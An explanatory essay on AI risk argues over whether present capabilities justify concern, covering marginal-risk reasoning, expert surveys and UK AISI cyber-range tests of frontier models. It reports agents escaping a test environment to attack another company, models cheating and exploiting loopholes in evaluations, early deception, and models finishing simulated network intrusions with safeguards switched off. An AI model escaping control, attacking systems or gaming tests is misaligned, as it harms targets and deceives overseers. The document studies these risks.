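# Do current AI capabilities justify concern, and would further progress increase it?

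## The argument and the terms it uses

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or people using them, will cause serious harm. Much of the public debate concerns two kinds of future system, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. Most writers use AGI to mean a system that can do almost everything a human can. A superintelligence would far exceed human ability. Another argument for taking the risk seriously is that the abilities current systems have already shown give some reason for concern about crime, public safety, jobs, persuasion and users' wellbeing, and that this reason will get stronger if the systems improve or spread.

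"Concern" here means the attention and protective effort that a risk merits. It comes in degrees and does not require certainty of harm, just as people buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. A demonstrated capability is something people have observed an AI system do, in a test or in everyday use, rather than something they forecast.

### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument is this:

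1. AI systems have demonstrated certain abilities. They write fluent text tailored to one reader, for example, and they imitate voices.
2. Those abilities suffice for some harm to society.
3. So some concern is due now.
4. More capable systems, or the same systems in more hands, would enlarge the harm.
5. Nothing known rules such progress out.
6. So concern should grow with progress.

The first three lines of the argument are enough to make the case for concern now, so even someone who expects AI never to improve again can accept it. The weak step is the one from ability to harm. A model that performs well in a laboratory hurts nobody until someone misuses it or relies on it where it fails. Even then, the harm counts against AI only to the extent that it exceeds what older tools already allowed. Researchers call this excess "marginal risk".

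The claim about the future, "Nothing known rules such progress out", is only a claim about possibility. Someone who gives rapid progress one chance in ten and someone who thinks it nearly certain can both accept it, though they will want very different amounts of preparation. Refuting the claim requires a fundamental obstacle, meaning a limit that more money, computing power or engineering cannot overcome. A practical limit that makes progress slower or more expensive is not enough. Even a fundamental obstacle to better models would not rule out diffusion, the spread of existing abilities through falling prices, free downloads and adoption by organisations.

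### How the argument developed

Brundage, Avin and colleagues published an early and unusually careful version of the argument, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in February 2018, after a workshop in Oxford on the deliberate misuse of AI. They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. They expected existing threats to expand, new ones to appear, and the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

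Their reasoning is mostly about costs, as email fraud illustrates. Sending one crude message to a million people costs a criminal almost nothing per victim but rarely succeeds. Studying a single victim and posing as a friend or colleague (spear phishing) succeeds more often, but the criminal has to pay for hours of skilled labour. Software that does the research and writing cheaply weakens this trade-off, even if it is no cleverer than an ordinary con artist. People who could not afford the labour can now attack, people who could afford it can attack more often, and victims who were once not worth the trouble become worth it.

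To illustrate the new threats, Brundage and colleagues pointed to tasks no human could do, such as steering every drone in a swarm. On many tasks, they wrote, there appeared to be "no principled reason" why human performance should be the ceiling, though they warned readers not to expect quick progress on any given one. They predicted these changes "absent the development of adequate defenses", since defenders as well as attackers can use a program that finds flaws in software, and they limited their case to crime and security, setting aside mass unemployment and other indirect effects.

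Much of this was still a forecast in 2018, and an episode from the following year shows how the argument can fail for a particular model. OpenAI, an American AI developer, had just built GPT-2, an early language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more), and invited researchers to dinner to discuss its dangers. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, went on Google's behalf to argue that the caution was unreasonable. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, still holds that the fears about GPT-2 were unfounded and that it harmed nobody. But he now thinks he was right for the wrong reason, because GPT-2 was too incompetent to do damage, and that the people who worried about its successors had reasoned better than he had. Whether a model is capable enough to cause harm therefore has to be assessed again for each generation.

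By 2023 far more people were using language models. In late March of that year Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur who doubted that such models would lead to AGI at all, took up the argument in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. He described the danger of "mediocre AI", unreliable software with many users and growing access to the outside world. He thought the danger depended mainly on access, since a person of modest intelligence who holds the nuclear codes is more dangerous than a genius who does not. Marcus declined to say how likely serious harm was ("We have no earthly idea") or to rank AI against other dangers. Sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, he wrote, but that is no reason to stop working on sepsis. He added that future technology could well make things worse.

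Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the best-known statement of the claim about further progress in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They wrote that misinformation and algorithmic discrimination were already evident, and that society should expect ongoing harms to grow as companies built systems able to act by themselves. They saw "no fundamental reason for AI progress to slow or halt at human-level abilities", and noted that AI had already passed human performance in strategy games and in predicting protein shapes. They also expected progress to continue because technology companies had the cash to enlarge their biggest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training methods 2.5 times more efficient each year. The examples of games and proteins are evidence against a ceiling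 at human ability, but they don't rule out some other ceiling.

Later that year, the news outlet The Information reported that AI models were improving more slowly than before. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, published by Vox in December 2024, Kelsey Piper argued that even if this was true, it mattered less than people thought. If nobody ever trained a larger model, she wrote, "existing technology is sufficient for large-scale disruptive changes", because businesses had barely begun to apply it. "Disruptive" covers good changes as well as bad ones, so her article supports the claim about diffusion better than the claim about harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", also called existing capabilities "greatly underutilized", in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. One reason, they wrote, is that a model may have an ability but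 not exercise it reliably. That leaves plenty of room for use to spread, but it is also a reason to expect the spread to be slow.

In 2025, Carlini matched each worry to a level of AI capability. He judged that large-scale phishing needed models not much better than those of the day, that mass surveillance probably needed slightly better ones, and that mass unemployment needed models "quite a bit better". He placed an individual using AI to make a biological weapon further along the scale, and AI systems that eliminate humanity at the far end. On this view, "is AI dangerous?" has no single answer, and someone can accept the worries that require little further progress while rejecting those that require much more.

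Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* restated the case in 2026. The publication worries that people who doubt AGI, or who tire of arguments over its definition, dismiss every other AI risk too. A model that is superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere could do serious damage, and Transformer expects the first society-wide harms to come from such systems. It cites the upheaval in translators' work as one effect already visible. It concedes that the argument doesn't cover every risk, since some, including loss of control over AI, do rely on AGI.

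### Concern, catastrophe and policy

Writers on AI often conflate the claims that concern is justified, that catastrophe is likely, and that governments or companies should adopt a particular policy. The six steps above lead only to the first claim.

A prediction of catastrophe needs further premises about how large the harm could become and why nobody would stop it. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) explore what could go wrong by describing how small present-day examples might escalate, but they concede that AI was not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk on their list. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre lists harms from job loss to mass surveillance, says that existing systems are already causing many of them, and asks readers to imagine each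 with "dramatically more powerful AI". He goes much further than Hendrycks and his colleagues, concluding that humanity is extremely likely to lose control. That conclusion depends on separate claims about races between companies and states and about the difficulty of giving AI reliable goals, which a reader could reject while accepting the whole list of present harms.

An argument for a policy also needs the premises that the measure would work and that its downsides are acceptable. Brundage and colleagues made four mild recommendations, such as closer work between policymakers and technical researchers. Bengio and colleagues held a similar view of present harms but expected much faster progress, and they asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to be ready to license or halt the development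 of exceptionally capable systems. Carlini advises settling whether there is anything to worry about before arguing over how much to worry and what to do.

The argument is hard to refute because it concludes only that AI merits "some concern", but that conclusion is uninformative, since cars, kitchen knives and email merit some concern too. To be informative, it must specify how much concern, about which harm and on what evidence.

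The same form of argument is also used to support a different concern, that people might wrong AI systems. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will matter morally for their own sake by about 2035. One of their two arguments is that consciousness might suffice for moral standing, certain computations might suffice for consciousness, and near-future systems might perform those computations. They conclude only that companies should acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies, and they take no position on how people should treat an AI system that did matter morally. Their case depends on a property nobody knows how to observe, whereas the argument from capabilities depends on things people have watched AI do. Caution is also less straightforward in their case, because treating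 a mere object as a being with interests could cause grave harm too.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so which models count changes as developers release better ones. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to scrutinize these few systems most closely because they expected them to have the most hazardous and least predictable capabilities.

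An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using software tools, with little human direction. The model inside may be the same one that answers questions in a chat window, but with different software around it. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, could not act by itself, but as Bengio and colleagues recount, people quickly adapted it to browse the web, design and run chemistry experiments, and operate other software. Marcus's point about access applies here, since an agent can do things that a chatbot can only describe.

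Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from causing harm or helping someone cause it. Developers train models to refuse some requests and use filters to screen inputs and outputs. A safeguard blocks an ability without removing it. For example, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), the American developer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it to vetted customers. Safeguards also block some legitimate requests, though Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer of these than before. Safeguards cannot address every concern. As Aguirre observes, refusing to help build a bomb does nothing about lost jobs, which follow from uses the developer permits.

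Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers it learned in training) and run the model on their own machines. Its maker cannot withdraw it afterwards or keep its safeguards in place. The maker of a closed model can do both, because customers can use it only through the maker's service or a partner's.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, combines several into an Intelligence Index, giving equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge and reasoning. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, because models had saturated it, meaning that they scored so near the top that the test no longer separated them. Developers can also tune a model to questions they have seen,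 so 60% of the October version of the index rests on tests whose questions or answers stay private. In that version the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. This figure only loosely measures how far open-weight models lag, because the tests had also changed and the developer of the model counted as open-weight had not yet released its weights. Benchmark scores measure capability rather than propensity, which is how likely a system is to use a capability harmfully.

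Which model leads in early December 2026 depends on the measure. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 65 on the Intelligence Index at its highest effort setting and ranked first of 74 models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The top score on 27 October had been 58. In late November, the blogger Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reported that Fable still led at that setting but tied with its rivals at 62 one setting lower. Users who vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them prefer Google's models. Gemini 4 Carbon came first and Fable 5.2 seventh in the website Arena's ranking for 16 to 22 November, which IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces. OpenAI released its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. All of these models are closed. On 1 December,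 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of the company's next class of models as still to come, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

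## What must hold for a capability to justify concern

Several things have to happen before an AI system's capability hurts someone. Someone needs access to the system. That person has to attempt something harmful, or the system has to do it without anyone asking. The attempt has to work, get past any defences, and leave damage that the victims can't easily undo.

Suppose a program has been shown to imitate a woman's voice from a short recording. Her father will lose money to a criminal using it only if several other conditions hold. The criminal must obtain the program and a recording, and must think this fraud more worthwhile than older kinds. The father must believe the voice on the phone. His bank must let the payment through and then fail to recover it. A laboratory test in which listeners cannot tell the copy from the original is evidence only about whether the father will believe the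 voice, and it is imperfect evidence because the listeners have never met his daughter.

A system can also start the chain by itself. This was mostly a theoretical worry until 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Nobody has to intend harm in such a case, but the attack still has to succeed and the target still has to lose something of value.

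Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the same method to the most extreme outcomes. They treat the initial failure, its spread, people's failure to stop it, and the failure to recover as separate steps, and hold that each transition needs its own argument. An excellent exam result is therefore not evidence of a complete route to extinction. These steps do not all apply to every risk, though. A system with little autonomy can do severe harm if its user intends it, and blocking one route helps less if another stays open.

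### Expected harm and marginal risk

The chain reduces to a multiplication:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × success rate × damage per success

Access and motive determine the number of attempts. The success rate depends on the attacker's ability and the defences. Because the factors multiply, modest changes in several of them can produce a large change in the total, and if any factor is zero, so is the total.

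Leaving out a step can badly distort an estimate of expected harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of a medical chatbot that gives wrong advice 1% of the time. It multiplies that rate by an average liability claim of $500,000 to get an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. This is only an illustration, but it assumes that every wrong answer leads to a claim. If one wrong answer in a thousand did, the expected cost would be $5.

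To find out what AI adds, an analyst has to compare the total with a baseline. In an invented example, criminals attempt a certain fraud on companies 1,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. AI then makes the fraud cheaper and more convincing, so attempts double and the success rate rises to 1.5%. Companies respond by phoning back to confirm every large payment, which halves the success rate.

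| Situation (invented) | Attempts a year | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 1% | $1m | $10m |
| With AI, before defences respond | 2,000 | 1.5% | $1m | $30m |
| With AI, after defences respond | 2,000 | 0.75% | $1m | $15m |

The marginal risk is $5 million a year, the difference between the last row and the first. An analyst who stopped at the middle row would report $20 million. One who looked only at success rates would conclude that AI had made companies safer, because 0.75% is less than 1%.

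Even the $5 million depends on what would have happened without AI. If companies would have started phoning back anyway, the loss without AI would have fallen to $5 million, and AI's contribution is $10 million. The sum also omits the wages of the people who make the calls, which are a cost of AI but would not appear in any fraud statistic. Nor does an average show how bad the worst outcome could be. Five thefts of $1 million have the same expected cost as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5 billion, but a society may reasonably fear the second more, especially if it could not recover.

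*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. The analyst first names the threat and the likely attacker, then establishes how much of the harm already happens and what defenses already exist. Next, the analyst presents evidence of what the model adds compared with, for example, web search or a closed model. Finally, the analyst estimates how easily defenders can adapt and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They argued that those studies could not, on their own, show that open-weight models had increased the risk, though they did not call the studies wrong.

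Kapoor and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about two cases. The first was sexual images of real people made without consent. Abusers had long used Photoshop to make them, and a bot on Telegram had already produced over 100,000 such images of women. Open-weight image models still added a lot to what abusers could do. People could adapt the models to depict a specific person, someone without skills could then use the adapted version, and many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. The researchers judged that the marginal risk was considerable and that the plausible defences would be difficult.

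The other case was software that searches for security flaws. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk low. Attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with an open-weight model. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly shift the balance towards attackers. By the end of 2025, criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations. The low rating is now out of date, but the procedure that produced it shows which assumptions to recheck.

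Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure doesn't weigh a model's risks against the benefits of releasing it, and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. A single comparison on release day would not be enough, because users can later remove a model's protections or fine-tune it (train it further) for a new purpose.

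### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case that the middle of the chain will hold AI back. Their definition of "normal" is broad enough to include electricity and the internet. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

They distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change the outside world. An AI system may be capable of running a power station, but it can't do so until someone connects it to one. People can therefore intervene by withholding access, and a more capable model is not necessarily more powerful. However, this safeguard depends on the restraint of whoever grants access. A company that gives an AI agent its passwords to save time makes the agent more powerful without any advance in AI.

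Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slow. In slides on their essay, Narayanan describes how researchers first invent a method, such as the language model, and companies then build it into products, such as a code editor. Some individuals adopt these products early, and much later people adapt their habits and institutions to the technology. He sees a "big gap between models and products", and says that testing a model doesn't show whether the product is useful. In safety-critical fields, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to lag behind technical ability by decades, because organisations and regulators change slowly.

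They also want the main defences placed where an attack would land. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of email filters, which can catch a phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it. A safeguard inside the model is harder to make work, because a program's owner and a thief can send identical requests to look for flaws in it.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that businesses adopt AI slowly, forecasts of sudden mass unemployment are doubtful. But criminals can do harm with AI before it is widely adopted, since one gang may be enough to harm thousands of people. A hospital has to be confident that a diagnostic system works before replacing anything with it, and it answers to regulators, insurers and patients. A fraudster has no such oversight and can use a tool that fails 99 times out of 100, provided that each attempt takes little money and effort. Criminals do face obstacles,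 since they still have to launder the money, and a would-be poisoner still has to obtain and handle the poison. But these obstacles differ from the ones that slow down a hospital, so slow adoption in business is little evidence of how much they limit crime.

A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, admires the essay but similarly notes that its argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that the gradual arrival of AI's effects doesn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. The blogger still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

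Gradual harm can also be severe. Kasirzadeh describes two routes to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. On the "decisive" route, a superintelligent system causes one abrupt disaster. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a shock that a healthy society would have withstood causes a collapse. Greenhouse gas emissions do damage in a similar way, adding up even though each one has little effect.

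This requires the harms to interact. One AI system may use another's mistaken output and make the mistake worse. A government that watches its citizens more closely may provoke resistance, which it answers with more surveillance. Kasirzadeh develops the idea in a scenario set in 2040, in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, criminals break into household devices, and fabricated material has made public debate almost impossible.

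If harms interact, adding them up one at a time gives too low a total. An attack on the power grid, for example, does more damage in a country where nobody believes official announcements. But the 2040 scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so counting today's harms can't show how close we are to them. Societies also recover between shocks, so supporting the accumulative route would require evidence that AI-related harms arrive faster than institutions recover from them. Present evidence of fraud or of lonely chatbot users justifies concern about those harms, but it is only a weak reason to expect collapse.

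### Four years without a catastrophe

OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and no AI catastrophe has followed. How reassuring is that?

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability *p* every year, and the years are independent. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)⁴, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 53%. At the usual 95% confidence level, four such years therefore rule out only yearly probabilities above about 53%, and almost nobody proposed one that high. If *p* were 10%, four years without a catastrophe would still happen about two times in three. Ruling out 10% at the same confidence level would take 29 such years, and ruling out 1% would take 299.

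The quiet years justify a small change in belief. Someone who began undecided between 10% a year and 1% a year should now favour the lower figure by about 59 to 41. Even that change may be too large, because the models of 2023 could do much less than those of 2026, which makes a quiet 2023 poor evidence about 2027.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. NDTV reports that the experts saw a 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody introduced more safeguards. They defined catastrophic harm as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Spread evenly, 10% over five years is about 2% a year. If that rate had applied since ChatGPT's launch, four years without such harm would still have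 been 92% likely.

Fraud is common, so if AI had been doubling the number of successful frauds every year, four years of reasonable statistics would show it. The absence of a harm so far is a good argument against a claim that it happens constantly, but a very poor one against a claim that it happens rarely.

### Waiting for clear evidence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published on 1 July 2026, says that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well but may get clear evidence only after the chance to act has passed. Its central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with growing capabilities.

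The risk of waiting for clear evidence depends on the harm. Victims report fraud every week, so a government can watch the figures and change its policy after a bad year. If a disaster occurs once in fifty years, the first clear evidence may be the disaster itself. Waiting is also risky when an action can't be undone, such as releasing an open-weight model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma" and also warns that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures. Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to this risk. As oliviahelens summarises their position, drastic measures that assume superintelligence will be hard to control would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, restricting open-weight models would sacrifice some of the benefits that Kapoor and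 colleagues list. These include independent safety research and less dependence on a few suppliers, which matters because everyone who builds on the same model inherits its flaws.

The panel's point is also not enough on its own, because "by the time we know, it will be too late" could be said of any imaginable danger, including ones that don't exist. It can excuse a lack of final proof, but not a lack of evidence that the danger has a working mechanism.

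In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that policymakers should consider modelling, simulation, comparisons with past technologies, and tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave, as well as observed harms. Medicine can insist on randomised trials because its science is mature, they write, whereas the science of evaluating AI is not. They also argue for assessing risks early, warning that early choices are hard to reverse and citing the design of the internet. But a bad early regulation might be just as hard to reverse as a bad early design.

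The standard of evidence should also depend on the proposed response. Asking companies to report accidents requires less evidence than banning a class of models, because it imposes less of a burden, is easier to reverse, and produces the missing data. Bommasani and colleagues recommend reporting systems and independent evaluations, which would both produce evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose expectations of AI differ greatly from those of the people most worried about it, also make reducing uncertainty a top policy goal.

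### How researchers grade their concern

For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a research group questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, 15% of those it reached. Of these, 1,345 rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was:

- 86% for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes
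- 79% for the manipulation of public opinion on a large scale
- 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses
- 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations
- 71% for worse economic inequality

Every scenario on the list got more than 30%. The survey's paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), acknowledges that the ratings don't show whether respondents thought a scenario especially likely, especially disastrous or both. Deepfakes may rank first because they are nearly certain, and engineered viruses may rank high because one success could kill millions. The two risks call for different precautions. The ratings are also weak evidence about how much concern current systems justify, because they cover the next thirty years.

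Of the 671 respondents AI Impacts asked, about 55% said that people's concerns about future AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

The Delphi study asked about a shorter period, 2025 to 2030. Each expert chose the three risks that worried them most from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). These shares are not directly comparable with AI Impacts' 86%, because respondents to that survey could rate all 11 scenarios as extreme, whereas experts here had only three votes. Random voting would have given each risk 12.5%, so the leading risk got about twice its random share, which is far from consensus. The experts' concerns also differed from the severity ratings, which came only from specialists in each risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth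 for concern but twentieth for severity.

Estimates of the chance of extinction attract more attention than these ratings. In 2023, an AI Impacts survey got a median answer of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, for human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the general question had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Only 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

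A bigger problem is that nobody can check such numbers against a record of past extinctions. The answers also depend on how the question is asked. In a related study that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude between versions of the question, and were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of other rare events. The surveys are decent evidence that many AI researchers take the possibility seriously. A government can't use them to determine whether the probability is 1% or 20%, but the argument from present capabilities doesn't depend on that number.

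### Documented and uncertain harms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to an agreed list of the evidence for each risk. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Kapoor and Kasirzadeh belonged to the writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, though any of them may disagree with parts of it. The report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks that are already causing documented harms from those that are more uncertain but could be severe. Most of their categories contain some of each.

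| Risk | What the evidence showed by late 2025 | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and intimate imagery | Criminals and abusers use AI-generated content for all of these | How common and how severe the harm is |
| Influence and manipulation | In experiments, AI text can change beliefs as well as human text does; some people use it to manipulate, but not yet widely | Whether use will grow as models improve |
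| Cyberattacks | Criminal and state-linked groups use AI; in one competition an agent found 77% of the flaws in real software | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions | How far material obstacles still stop people |
| Unreliable systems | Models invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading advice | Whether developers will fix these failures |
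| Loss of control | Models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, but lack the abilities needed to escape control | Whether and when they will acquire those abilities |
| Jobs | No effect on total employment; signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations | Whether new jobs will offset the losses |
| Human autonomy | Early signs that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking; a small share of users of companion apps show more loneliness | How strong and lasting these effects are |

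Each risk lacks evidence at a different step in the chain from capability to harm. With scams, every step has happened many times, but there is no count, so nobody can estimate the marginal risk. With biological weapons, the capability exists but the success rate is unknown. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that a model would help a novice. That is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it is not evidence that a novice would succeed. Harm to jobs requires no attacker or failed defence, since it can come from an employer using the product as its maker intended. Assessing that risk requires evidence of the net effect on workers.

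The row on loss of control is the most likely to be out of date. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025, so the "current systems" they judged incapable of escaping control are those of 2025. The evidence was already changing by then. Just before the report's launch in February 2026, Bengio told Transformer that "a number of concerns" had been "only theoretical until this year", and the magazine lists early signs of deception and cheating among the new abilities that worried him. The attack by OpenAI's agents came later and shows that agents can cause harm outside a test without anyone asking them to. It would count as loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense only if people also had no clear way to regain control.

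## Controlled tests of what models can do

To test a model's capabilities, researchers choose a fixed task, a scoring rule, a budget of time or computing, and the software through which the model will act. They often switch off the model's safeguards too, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it disabled the model's filters "to measure underlying capability", according to OpenAI.

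Each of these choices can change the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published the same figure in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but for a setup that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. In the foundation's standard setup, the model scored 62.7% on the same day.

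Test results also depend on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write. Researchers usually cap this number, and the cap for one of AISI's sets of cyber tasks is 2.5 million. AISI acknowledges that the cap "artificially lowers success rates", but without it the best models would succeed too often for the tasks to measure their ability.

Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer through a loophole hasn't shown the ability the test was meant to measure, so someone has to read what the model did as well as count its successes.

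### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI measures hacking ability partly with puzzles that test one skill at a time. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Real intrusions take dozens of steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and performance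 was still improving at that limit.

Three successes in only ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. The range was also an easy target, with no defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed to finish "Cooling Tower", a range with industrial equipment, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

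AISI then built a harder target, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to build, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier range, it contains no deliberately planted route to the goal. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, a Spanish-language news report. AISI gave the models no login credentials and told them to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, leaving them to work out how.

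AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, its hardened cyber range (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do so, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* gives the typical times and costs.

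| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

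Twelve successes out of twelve are much better evidence than three out of ten, but they don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have a 5% chance of succeeding all twelve times.

The jump from no successes to only successes may also exaggerate the newer models' lead. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 3% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish about 72%. This is only an illustration, because models can retry steps in a real range, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the share of attacks a model completes.

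Irregular, a security company, also compared the older and newer models and found smaller differences on individual skills. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra in simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, and from 51% to 52% in avoiding detection. On Zero Energy, however, AISI observed behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges: the Astra models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar problems, designed experiments and built their own tools.

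### A floor, but only for this network

AISI's technical report on Zero Energy spends a lot of space on the test's limitations, which Help Net Security lists. Several made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company:

- AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the attack.
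- AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects stored credentials, because they worked badly inside the simulation.
- The machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
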